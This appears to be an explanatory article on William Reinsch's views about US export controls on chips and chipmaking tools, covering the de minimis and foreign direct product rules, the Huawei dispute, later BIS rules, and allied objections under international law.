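# William Reinsch on the foreign direct product rule and the reach of US export controls abroad

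## Who is William Reinsch, and what is the thinking behind these views on export controls?

William Alan Reinsch is an American trade policy specialist who ran US controls on dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses) in the Clinton administration. He now writes a column on trade for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Several of his columns, and a series of longer reports with co-authors, cover US efforts to keep China from getting advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

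Those efforts depend on an unusual claim of US authority over some sales of foreign-made products by foreign companies to foreign customers. Two tests decide when these extraterritorial controls apply. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under US law when controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item falls under US law because its maker used specified US technology, software or equipment, even if the item contains no US parts. Reinsch has objected to expanding either test further. His objections come from an older view, which he traces to the 1990s, about how export controls harm the country that imposes them.

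### Licences, lists and the agency that runs them

A US company that wants to sell a sensitive product abroad may first need the government's permission, called an export licence. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which sales of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

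Dual-use goods make export controls hard to administer. A processor built for a commercial data centre can serve a weapons laboratory equally well, so a lot depends on who is buying it. BIS relies on exporters to find that out. In *Management Matters* (2026), a column about how the agency runs, Reinsch wrote that "know your customer" is the bureau's mantra.

During the Cold War the United States controlled entire classes of goods. Since the Clinton years, as Reinsch recounted in *Properly Protecting U.S. Security* (2021), officials have mostly looked at particular end users, case by case. The Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, fits that approach. The Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2019 and immediately issued a general licence (a standing permission) for a range of low-level items. Two rules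 that the department released on 2 December 2024 added 140 companies to the list, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

In a 2022 interview with Lizzi Lee, *How did a Chinese chipmaking firm get through the U.S. export ban?*, published by The China Project, Reinsch said that putting a company on an export control list does not ban exports to it. Lee brought up a Wall Street Journal report that officials approved 94 percent of requests to export US technology to China. Reinsch thought the report was misleading, partly because its data came from 2020 and most of its quotations came from former Trump administration officials.

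Even an approval can come too late to be of much use. BIS has 90 days to decide an application, but in *Management Matters*, Reinsch cited a CSIS survey in which more than half of the respondents from the semiconductor sector reported average reviews of over 180 days. He blamed the bureau's current leadership for requiring the under secretary to review every application. Many high-tech products are marketable for only a few years, so a six-month wait can use up a good part of that time.

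### Who makes advanced chips and the tools to make them

The leading manufacturers of advanced chips include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. They buy their chipmaking tools from other companies. A chip factory holds 1,200 tools on average, each costing millions of dollars, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich. Tools account for about three quarters of the capital spending on a new factory, and some cost more than $150 million each.

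Most of the leading toolmakers are based in the United States, Japan or the Netherlands. The first row of the table comes from the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), and the rest come from Reinsch and his co-authors.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Notable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints circuit patterns on the silicon wafer with light | ASML (Netherlands) |
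| Deposition | Lays thin films of material on the wafer | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Veeco (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); ASM (Netherlands); Aixtron (Germany) |
| Etching | Carves the printed pattern into the material | Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA (US); Tokyo Electron, Hitachi, Screen (Japan) |
| Process control | Measures and inspects wafers during production | KLA, Applied Materials, Onto Innovation (US); Lasertec (Japan); Zeiss (Germany) |
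| Testing | Finds defective chips | US companies among the leaders |

The first row differs from the others because ASML is the only company that ships extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require. It also has about 90 percent of the market for the next most capable kind of lithography machine. A Chinese factory that loses access to an American etching tool can try Tokyo Electron, but no other company can sell it an EUV machine. Reinsch and colleagues call ASML's EUV machines a prime example of the power of export controls, and direct their criticism at controls on tools that several countries make.

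A company may also manufacture far from its headquarters. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, has roughly half of its global production in Singapore, according to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A law that stopped at the US border would miss much of what American toolmakers build.

### Reinsch's career

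Reinsch spent 20 years on Capitol Hill, most of them as a senior legislative assistant to John Heinz, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, and then to John D. Rockefeller IV, a Democrat from West Virginia. From 1994 to 2001 he was under secretary of commerce for export administration, in charge of administering and enforcing dual-use export controls.

He then spent 15 years as president of the National Foreign Trade Council, which "represents multinational companies ...", according to his CSIS biography. There he led efforts in favour of open markets and against unilateral sanctions, according to an Inter-American Dialogue biography. Over the same years, 2001 to 2016, he sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. He later joined CSIS as its Scholl Chair in International Business.

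Reinsch retired from CSIS on 29 March 2026 but keeps the title of non-resident senior adviser. His column has continued, with an instalment called *Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers* published on 24 November 2026. It covers export controls only occasionally because he finds the field "like quicksand".

Reinsch traces his scepticism about tight controls to the Pentagon of the 1990s, before his years with the trade council.

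### The argument of "Walk the Line"

In his 2020 column *Walk the Line*, Reinsch set out to explain why a military establishment might sensibly argue for selling more technology abroad. At the time, officials disagreed about whether to tighten the de minimis rule against Huawei. The Commerce Department wanted the stricter rule and the Defense Department opposed it, the reverse of their usual positions.

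Reinsch began by saying that more than 25 years earlier, armed forces had started to move towards "smart" weapons and real-time information about the enemy, both of which need semiconductors and sophisticated software. The newest generations of that technology came from private companies. William Perry, a Pentagon official who later became secretary of defense, was quick to see that this made a modern military only as strong as the commercial high-tech sector behind it.

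Military orders, however, were a small part of those companies' revenue, and a growing part came from exports. The Pentagon relied heavily on foreign customers to keep its suppliers healthy, so the government had to let the companies sell to them. If it refused a licence, a foreign competitor could take the sale, earn the money and move ahead, and the American company might drop to second or third place in its field.

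Export control officials therefore had to "walk a fine line". If controls were too loose, adversaries would get technology that the United States did not want them to have. Tight controls cut American companies' earnings and gave opponents a reason to develop sophisticated weaponry of their own. Reinsch added that the task had become harder since the 1990s, because so many products now clearly had both civilian and military uses that any decision would probably do some harm.

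The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second depends on conditions that the column leaves unstated. A refused licence hands business to a competitor only if the competitor has something comparable to sell and its own government allows the sale. Lost revenue harms defence only if the company would have spent it on research. Reinsch offers no figures on either point, and an official could not use the argument to work out which error is larger in a particular case. The argument does show that over-control can harm national security, which is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that the strictest rule is always the safest.

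Reinsch has since become less sure that the line can be found at all. In 2020 he wrote that the right answer "remains the same" as it had been for 25 years, but in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026) he thought there might be no right answer. He wrote the later piece after the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, an episode that Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Reinsch repeated the case against over-control, listing night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among the fields where strict US rules had pushed buyers towards alternatives. But he also conceded that technology always leaks, and that this mattered little only while the United States had no hostile near-competitor, as it does now. He used the analogy of a marathon, which a runner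 can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and said that running faster had always been the better course.

### Tools before chips

If controls must be selective, Reinsch would rather restrict the tools that make chips than the chips themselves. In *Properly Protecting U.S. Security*, he praised the Biden administration for leaning that way. He explained his reasoning most plainly in the second part of *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* (2022), using the proverb about giving someone a fish or teaching them to fish. A country that buys chips has to come back for more, but it can supply itself once it has the tools and knows how to use them. The 2021 column adds that sales of older chips bring in money that American companies need to design the next generation.

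Controls on tools may well be the more effective kind, but the preference for them conflicts a little with the fine line, since toolmakers need export revenue too. Two years after the United States imposed broad new chip controls in October 2022, Reinsch reported in *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that the loss of revenue had been small for chipmakers and larger for toolmakers.

Choosing the right target also left open how hard to press, and here Reinsch had misgivings. In the first part of *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, a week before the column with the proverb, he described the aim of US policy since at least the Clinton years as keeping an adversary one or two generations behind. He now saw hints of a different aim, which was to degrade what China could already do. Washington was reportedly urging ASML to stop selling China some of its older machines, of a type that governments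 had previously allowed it to export. Toolmakers were also reporting that the threshold for a US licence had moved from equipment capable of 10-nanometre chips to equipment capable of 14-nanometre chips. (Chipmakers label generations in nanometres, and a larger number means an older one.)

Reinsch credited the administration with seeking Dutch agreement instead of acting alone. But he was not convinced that denying China tools it already had was the right policy, especially during a global chip shortage, and he thought it might be too late. According to one report, China was already making 7-nanometre chips. If that was true, he wrote, the new threshold might already have failed. He was also uneasy about controls imposed for human rights reasons. These might not be bad, but they turned a system for guarding technology into a system of sanctions, and he questioned whether the Commerce Department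 had the capability and budget to enforce it.

Reinsch relied on press reports and company statements, and he acknowledged that the administration might describe its goal as merely freezing Chinese progress. The October 2022 controls confirmed his reading of the direction of policy. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes their combined purpose as limiting China's technological development in microelectronics for the foreseeable future.

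### The main texts, their authors and their funders

Reinsch signed all of these columns alone. The longer studies are joint work and belong to a CSIS series planned in four parts, on packaging, tools, subcomponents and design. Jack Whitney, Matthew Schleich and Reinsch wrote the first, on advanced packaging, which means connecting several chips into one unit. The second covers chipmaking tools. Reinsch and Altynay Junusova wrote the third, on the software engineers use to design chips. Whitney, Schleich and Junusova all worked at CSIS as interns or research assistants.

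| Date | Text | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Walk the Line* | Reinsch |
| 2021 | *Properly Protecting U.S. Security* | Reinsch |
| 2022 | *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, Part I and Part II | Reinsch |
| 4 October 2024 | *The Double-Edged Sword*: advanced packaging | Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch |
| Late 2024 | *Designing Out U.S. Technology* | Reinsch |
| 19 November 2024 | *The Double-Edged Sword*: chipmaking tools | Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich |
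| 6 October 2025 | *The Double-Edged Sword*: design software | Reinsch and Junusova |
| 2026 | *Management Matters* | Reinsch |
| 2026 | *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* | Reinsch |

The 2024 report on tools is the fullest statement of the argument that controls push Chinese buyers away from American suppliers. Two chipmaking tool companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for it, as CSIS discloses on the report's page. Applied Materials competes in deposition, etching and process control, and Onto Innovation competes in process control. The report lists all three among the markets where American companies stand to lose most. It recommends that the United States limit further unilateral controls on tool sales, and both funders would profit if it did.

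The funding does not prove that the findings are wrong. Reinsch was making the same case in 2020, four years before the report, so he did not form his opinion because of the money. The same two companies and the industry group SEMI ESDA also helped fund the study of design software, in which Reinsch and Junusova concluded that losing customers to rival technology was a lesser threat than workforce shortages and weak enforcement. Funding can still influence which questions researchers take up and whose difficulties they hear about. The columns contain little data, so the evidence for the argument comes largely from the funded reports, whose figures on lost sales need checking against sources with no stake in the Chinese market.

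## How does US law reach a chip or a tool made in another country?

US export law covers a chipmaking tool from Singapore or a processor from Taiwan only if the item is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security. US-origin goods are subject to the EAR anywhere in the world, but foreign-made products are subject to them only if the de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule applies. Part 734 of the regulations contains both tests.

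An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Other parts of the regulations determine whether it needs one, and BIS can change them without changing which items the EAR covers. In January 2026, for instance, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips to China, but it did not change Part 734, which sets the scope of the EAR.

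### Counting the US parts

The de minimis rule depends on a percentage:

US share = (value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

Both values are normally market prices. If the share is at or below the threshold, US law does not reach the item unless a direct product rule applies.

An American part counts as "controlled" only if sending it alone to the final destination would require a licence. BIS tells manufacturers to ignore licence requirements based on who the buyer is, including those of the Entity List, so a part that needs a licence for China only because the buyer is on that list adds nothing to the total. American technology used to design or produce the item doesn't count either.

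The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for countries under the broadest US embargoes, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

The threshold is zero for lithography machines used to produce certain advanced chips, unless the country exporting them has put such machines on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. The threshold is also zero for many advanced chipmaking tools that contain a controlled US-origin chip, if they are going to Macau or to a country in "Country Group D:5", the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

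To see how much the threshold matters, suppose a company outside the United States builds a chipmaking tool worth $10 million. The tool contains $2 million of American parts, all of which would need a licence for the tool's destination, so the US share is 20 percent.

| Sale of the invented tool | Threshold | Result under the de minimis rule |
|---|---|---|
| To China, with no special provision | 25 percent | Outside the EAR |
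| To Iran | 10 percent | Subject to the EAR |
| To China, if the tool is of a specified advanced kind and one of its parts is a controlled US-origin chip | Zero | Subject to the EAR |

The result also depends on the price. If the company sold the same machine for $7.5 million, the US share would rise to 26.7 percent and an ordinary sale to China would come under US law. If it kept the price at $10 million and replaced half of the American parts, the share would drop to 10 percent, low enough to pass the test even for Iran. A manufacturer that wants to avoid US jurisdiction therefore has a reason to buy fewer American parts.

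### Tracing the production process

If the company removes all $2 million of American parts, the US share falls to zero and the tool passes the de minimis test at every threshold. It may still be subject to the EAR because of how the company made it.

BIS has written about a dozen versions of the foreign direct product rule. Each sets a condition on technology and at least one on the product, the destination or the buyer. Most set conditions on all of these in some form.

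A product meets the technology condition if its maker directly used specified US technology or software to produce it. It also qualifies if it came from a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or from a plant with a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so one machine can be enough. A machine made outside the United States can count, such as an etching tool that an American company builds in Singapore from American technology.

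The product condition limits a rule to certain goods, although several versions cover any item that meets the technology condition. The condition on destination or buyer is generally met when the seller has "knowledge" of where the item is going or who will get it. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot avoid the rule simply by not asking.

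The conditions can be illustrated with the rule on chipmaking tools that BIS added in December 2024. If the hypothetical tool is of a kind the rule covers and is going to China, only the technology condition remains. The tool is subject to the EAR if the company's engineers used the specified US technology or software to make it. It is also subject to the EAR if they used none but the factory relies on a test machine that is a product of such technology.

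Even if the company has no American technology in its factory, a further provision of the December 2024 rule covers a tool that contains a chip from a plant with essential equipment derived from US technology. One inexpensive controller chip would be enough. A chip made without such equipment would be hard to find, because American companies supply so many of the tools in chip factories.

This provision reaches much further than the zero de minimis threshold, which applies to these tools only if they contain a US-origin chip. The company could avoid that threshold by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one, but the direct product rule would still apply if the Taiwanese factory used American equipment. The word "direct" has lost most of its ordinary meaning here, because US technology produced a machine, the machine helped to produce a chip, and the chip went into the tool. However,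 the company might not need a licence, because BIS exempts exports from some countries.

### The dispute over Huawei in 2020

The chip provision was the last in a series of extensions that began with Huawei. Because Huawei was on the Entity List, suppliers needed a licence to send it anything subject to the EAR. Foreign-made goods below the de minimis threshold were not subject to the EAR, so suppliers could send them without a licence.

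Reinsch's CSIS column *Walk the Line* recounts how manufacturers then realised they could keep supplying Huawei from factories outside the United States as long as they stayed under the threshold for US content. Since many companies already had factories in several countries, Reinsch called the threshold "effectively a loophole". Officials who wanted to close it proposed rules for Huawei that would cut the threshold from 25 to 10 percent and count all US content instead of only controlled content.

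Together, these changes would have extended US controls further than either one alone. Under the existing formula, a product with no controlled American parts has a US share of zero, whatever the threshold. Under the proposal, it would have been subject to the EAR if uncontrolled American parts made up more than a tenth of its value.

Reinsch sided with the Pentagon against the Commerce Department. He thought the commerce secretary had apparently been talked into overriding BIS, which had no permanent senior leadership at the time. His account drew on leaks about a dispute that was still unresolved, so it is better evidence of the two departments' positions than of how they reached them.

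The column also words the 25 percent test loosely. Reinsch wrote that US rules covered exports to Huawei only if more than 25 percent of "their national security content" was American. That would make controlled content the denominator, but the regulations use the value of the whole item. Suppose the invented $10 million tool contained $4 million of controlled parts, $2 million of it American. The US share would be 50 percent under Reinsch's wording, which would bring the tool under US law, but only 20 percent under the legal formula, which would not. The regulations also count parts that need a licence for reasons other than national security. This doesn't weaken the column's argument about the costs of tighter controls, but its wording is not a reliable test of whether a sale is legal.

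BIS kept the 25 percent threshold and rewrote the direct product rule instead. On 15 May 2020 it announced a version for Huawei and its listed affiliates, covering chips that foreign factories such as TSMC made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed.

BIS closed that gap on 17 August by extending the rule to any foreign-made item that met the technology condition, if the seller knew the item would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the sale. The rule is still in Part 734, labeled "footnote 1" after the note that marks the companies it covers on the Entity List.

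This was harsher than the plan the Pentagon had opposed. Suppliers could have stayed under a 10 percent threshold by replacing American parts, and the threshold would probably have missed the chips that mattered most. A processor that TSMC made to a Huawei design had little or no American content to count, because the de minimis formula ignores the technology behind a product. The August rule applied to that processor because TSMC made it with American equipment.

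### From one company to whole classes of goods

In February 2022 BIS moved its direct product rules into a single section of the regulations (*Foreign-Direct Product Rules*, 2022). It added several more rules over the next three years. The table leaves out the rules for satellites, military goods, Russia and Iran.

| Version | Products | Destination or buyer | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Items under national security controls | China, Russia and other countries of concern | Before 2020 |
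| Footnote 1 | Any item | Huawei and others with this footnote on the Entity List | 2020 |
| Footnote 4 | Any item | Companies with this footnote | 2022 |
| Advanced computing | Advanced chips and computers that contain them | Now worldwide | 2022 |
| Supercomputer | Any item | Supercomputers in China or Macau | 2022 |
| Chipmaking tools | Specified advanced tools | Macau and Country Group D:5 | 2024 |
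| Footnote 5 | Many other chipmaking tools | Companies with this footnote, and plants in Macau or Country Group D:5 that make certain advanced chips | 2024 |

The three rules of 2022 came in October, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The advanced computing rule covered a class of chips regardless of which company in China wanted them, whereas the earlier Huawei rule applied to almost any product but only a few buyers. The supercomputer rule covers any item that meets the technology condition if the seller knows that someone will use it to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China.

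BIS addressed foreign-made tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) noted that the rule took effect on 2 December 2024, although companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of it. The rule made two additions. The first covers the most sensitive tools and applies based on destination alone. The second covers many other tools and depends on the buyer, so a Chinese factory that makes only older chips may fall outside it if the factory has no footnote against its name. Both additions include the provision on tools that contain a chip.

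### Data centres and foundries in the rule of November 2026

These rules concern goods that change hands or cross a border. But a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without any chip going to China. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

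The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap by controlling the chips that do the computing. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS will review applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies.

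Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a rating of just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres that run as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work among them.

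A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies after the sale, even if they took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Morrison Foerster adds that companies cannot use the de minimis rule, so a US-origin chip in a foreign-made server stays under control however small its share of the server's value. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements are open to challenge.

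US authority over advanced AI chips still depends heavily on the direct product rule, because foreign foundries make so many of them. The new rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced, but keeps the worldwide scope of the advanced computing rule. An advanced AI chip made with American equipment in a Taiwanese factory is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

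BIS has also expanded the list of destinations that require a license to include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has presumed that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips when a foundry or packaging company exports them. A BIS notice from April 2026 describes three ways to overcome the presumption, through approved chip designers, approved packaging companies or authorised designers. The November rule leaves fewer of these open for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence. For example, a foreign foundry can no longer rely as easily on an approved packager to clear a chip for a little-known designer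 in Singapore.

In *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Detoured Through Southeast Asia*, a Korean-language article in the *Electronic Times*, Lee Hyung-doo (2026) reported that the change was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. Lee expected it to affect Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the approved-packager route to handle such orders quickly.

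The Treasury Department and the National Security Council helped BIS write and direct the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Foreign foundries and data-centre operators have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, but they must comply with it in the meantime.

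## Why do allies and foreign companies object, and what does Reinsch propose?

Allied governments object to the direct product rules because the rules override their decisions about what their companies may sell. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. He was talking about the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would put Dutch chipmaking tools under US controls if the Netherlands did not tighten its own.

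Foreign companies object on more practical grounds: they must work out for themselves whether US law covers a product, under rules that change often. In their 2024 report on chipmaking tools, Reinsch and colleagues quote a commenter who told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rules. The commenter thought everyone else would either not know whether they were complying or give up legal sales to be safe.

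### The argument over international law

A state normally makes law for its own territory and its own nationals. To regulate foreigners abroad, it needs one of a few recognised grounds. A technology's American origin is not one of them, because objects, unlike people and companies, have no nationality. Joop Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, therefore looks to the "protective principle", which lets a state legislate against conduct abroad that threatens its vital interests, such as its security or its currency. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting. A country may have no law against forging foreign banknotes, so the state that issues them needs the power to act.

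Voetelink, who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, finds that the direct product rules pass this test in principle. The oldest version passes easily, since it covers items under national security controls. The Huawei version passes because Washington feared that China would spy through hidden access points in Huawei's equipment. The 2022 rules on advanced chips and supercomputers are harder to justify, because developing AI is very different from espionage and the threat to the United States depends largely on China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. There is no closed list of vital interests, so a state could stretch the principle to cover almost anything. Voetelink wants Washington to explain much more carefully why each extension is necessary.

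The principle is an awkward fit for chipmaking tools in one respect, because the Dutch government, unlike a country that ignores forgers, has its own law on the subject and licenses exports of ASML's machines. It has considered much the same risk and set different limits.

In *Out of Control* (2026), a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Charlynn Teter accepts the protective principle but argues that the United States has gone beyond it. Teter mainly criticises the rules that apply to companies with footnotes on the Entity List. Under these rules, a French company could need a US licence to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese electronics firm if the cleaner's chips came from a factory with controlled US equipment. Teter reasons that BIS would have put vacuum cleaners on its control list if they were dangerous. This criticism is weaker against footnote 5, which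 covers only chipmaking tools.

International tribunals seldom question a state's view of its own security, but they can ask whether it holds that view in good faith. Teter doubts that the United States does. In late 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the extension for a year in exchange for China halting restrictions on rare-earth exports. Teter takes this as a sign that the extension was a bargaining chip in a trade war. That inference seems hasty, because a government can give up a genuine security measure to get something it needs more, and armed forces also need rare earths.

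The controls that China suspended as part of the bargain resembled the American rules. In October 2025 China claimed authority over certain foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The following month it suspended the claim until 10 November 2026, after which the rules apply again unless Beijing extends the suspension. China had already given itself the legal power to impose such controls, according to a March 2025 comparison of several countries' export control laws by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of CSIS.

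Teter and Voetelink also disagree about whether US law permits the rules. Voetelink thinks it does, because Congress clearly meant its export statutes to apply abroad. Teter replies that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and so cannot create jurisdiction that the country lacked before. Under the act, unilateral controls should also be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

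In practice, allies have to rely on diplomacy, because hardly anyone can get a court or trade panel to decide these questions. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against the United States without US consent. A World Trade Organization panel could rule, but the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body, so a losing government can put off any ruling indefinitely by appealing. Sovereign immunity keeps foreign governments out of US courts. Companies can sue there by arguing that BIS exceeded its powers or by contesting a particular penalty, but Teter thinks they are unlikely to win.

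### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

Diplomacy has resolved a similar dispute before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred American-owned or American-controlled foreign companies from selling certain oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even equipment they had made outside the United States. It also tightened an early version of the direct product rule. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, protested in August that no accepted principle of international law supported the measures. Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November, after talks produced an agreement on Western trade with the Soviet Union.

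Europeans would find it harder to make the legal part of that argument today. The US government defended the pipeline controls as foreign policy, which the protective principle does not cover. As Voetelink points out, the US government has cited national security for all its recent extensions of the direct product rule, and may have learned to do so from this episode. The way the dispute ended is more relevant to Reinsch's argument, because the United States gave up a unilateral control as part of a common policy with its allies.

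### The threat of 2024

After months of American persuasion, the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, but these were looser than the US rules. In July 2024 the Biden administration was considering applying the direct product rule to Japanese and Dutch companies, Semafor reported, citing Bloomberg. Allies regarded this threat as "draconian". They were reluctant to change their policies before the US presidential election in November, particularly when so much of their companies' revenue came from China.

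Foreign governments reportedly answered that they would not help enforce such a rule. This was a serious problem because whether a tool is controlled can depend on how the buyer uses it. Factories use the same kinds of etching machine to make older and newer chips, and a customer can lie about which it plans to make. Reinsch and colleagues point out that a supplier might unknowingly sell a tool for advanced production. BIS, working from Washington, would have trouble detecting this if the exporting country declined to investigate.

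Reinsch and his co-authors published their report two weeks before BIS issued its December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools. They relied on a Reuters story that the rule would exempt friendly countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They took this as evidence that Washington still hesitated to use the rule on important allies. They added that exempting the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron would make the rule much less useful for stopping foreign sales.

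The final rule exempted the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea. US officials had decided that South Korea lacked "equivalent controls", so the rule covered tools and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory for AI processors) shipped from there. South Korea could win an exemption later by adopting such controls. Allen and Goldston of CSIS see the exemptions and restrictions as an incentive for countries to align with the United States. In 2022, BIS similarly exempted countries that promised to match its controls on Russia.

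South Korea's treatment is hard to explain as hesitation, which counts against the 2024 report's reading. The report was partly right about the Netherlands and Japan, because they kept their exemptions despite having weaker controls than the United States. An exemption can also both avoid a quarrel with a government that has already adopted controls and give other governments a reason to adopt them.

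Allies tightened their controls around this time. The Netherlands added more lithography machines in September 2024, and both it and Japan announced further controls in January 2025. The timing is consistent with pressure having worked, but it is weak evidence. Germany added chipmaking equipment to its national list on 17 July 2024, the same week the threat became public, so its officials must have started work earlier.

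### Three options and a preference

Reinsch had explained why he disliked unilateral controls in the first part of *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, a 2022 CSIS column. He wrote that the United States was neither the only producer of advanced chipmaking tools nor the leader, so acting alone "would not get us very far". He borrowed Eric Hirschhorn's comparison of unilateral controls to damming half a river. Hirschhorn is also a former under secretary.

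The 2024 report turned this into a choice between three policies, which a government could also combine:

- extend the direct product and de minimis rules to catch more foreign sales;
- put economic or geopolitical pressure on allies to expand their own controls;
- cut US controls back to what multilateral agreements already require.

Reinsch and colleagues thought the last of these very unlikely on its own, because both American parties were so worried about China. It might not help much anyway, since Chinese buyers who had lost trust in American suppliers would not necessarily come back. Extending the US rules could block some foreign sales, but it would anger allies and give companies another reason to remove American technology from their products.

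The remaining option was to persuade allies to adopt similar controls, which the report calls "more promising". If American, Dutch and Japanese companies face the same restrictions, a Chinese factory gains nothing by switching from an American supplier to a Dutch or Japanese one. But toolmakers are influential in their home countries, and their governments have good reasons to protect their sales. Talks on a full agreement with the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly broken down over tools for memory chips and older logic chips (the kind that process data).

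The report therefore proposes that the United States offer cooperating countries something in return, such as intelligence or economic opportunities. The United States would probably also have to relax some of its own controls. The report suggests starting with memory chips and with logic chips at 14 and 16 nanometres, which the industry rarely considers advanced. Allies find the security case more convincing for tools that make 7-nanometre logic chips than for tools that make ordinary storage chips. Washington could also enforce the remaining controls better, which would make the concessions easier to defend at home.

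This is a coherent bargain, and a narrower list would be easier to enforce. It would also reopen part of the Chinese market to American toolmakers, including the report's funders. The authors' claim that appeals to shared security concerns have "clearly been unsuccessful" is less convincing. According to Allen and Goldston of CSIS, the first Trump administration reportedly won limits on ASML's most advanced machines in 2019 by showing Dutch leaders classified intelligence. A Dutch defence ministry memo the following year concluded that continued exports would raise the chance of a NATO country facing advanced weapons. Security arguments seem to have worked quite well for the most advanced equipment but badly for the rest.

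### A fifth regime

In the second part of *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge*, another CSIS column from 2022, Reinsch had already supported a proposal for cooperation through a "fifth regime" of countries that make the most advanced technology. He credited the idea to Kevin Wolf, a former BIS assistant secretary. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, was promoting it.

Four groups already coordinated export controls. Three cover nuclear technology, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, respectively. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and Reinsch thought it had two serious faults. Russia is a member, which probably makes agreement on new controls impossible, and members make decisions at only one meeting a year. Wassenaar's founding document also includes a commitment not to target any state, which makes the arrangement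 hard to use against China. A smaller group could avoid these problems, and it would not need many members because few countries make the technology in question.

Reinsch expected "a long slog". He did not know whether governments would act against China as readily as they had against Russia that year, since China was a much bigger market and more able to retaliate. They would also have to agree on what cooperation meant. They might just meet every few months to discuss trends, or give each member a veto over the others' exports, as the Western allies had done in COCOM, a Cold War body. Reinsch thought the answer was somewhere in between.

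Reinsch warned that under COCOM, some countries had wanted to control a technology only once their own companies dominated it, because the controls would then keep competitors out. That history gives the United States and its allies reason to suspect each other's motives. The 2024 report's concessions might ease the suspicion by requiring less of everyone, but Reinsch offers no test in his column for distinguishing a security control from a commercial one.

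### What allied law allows

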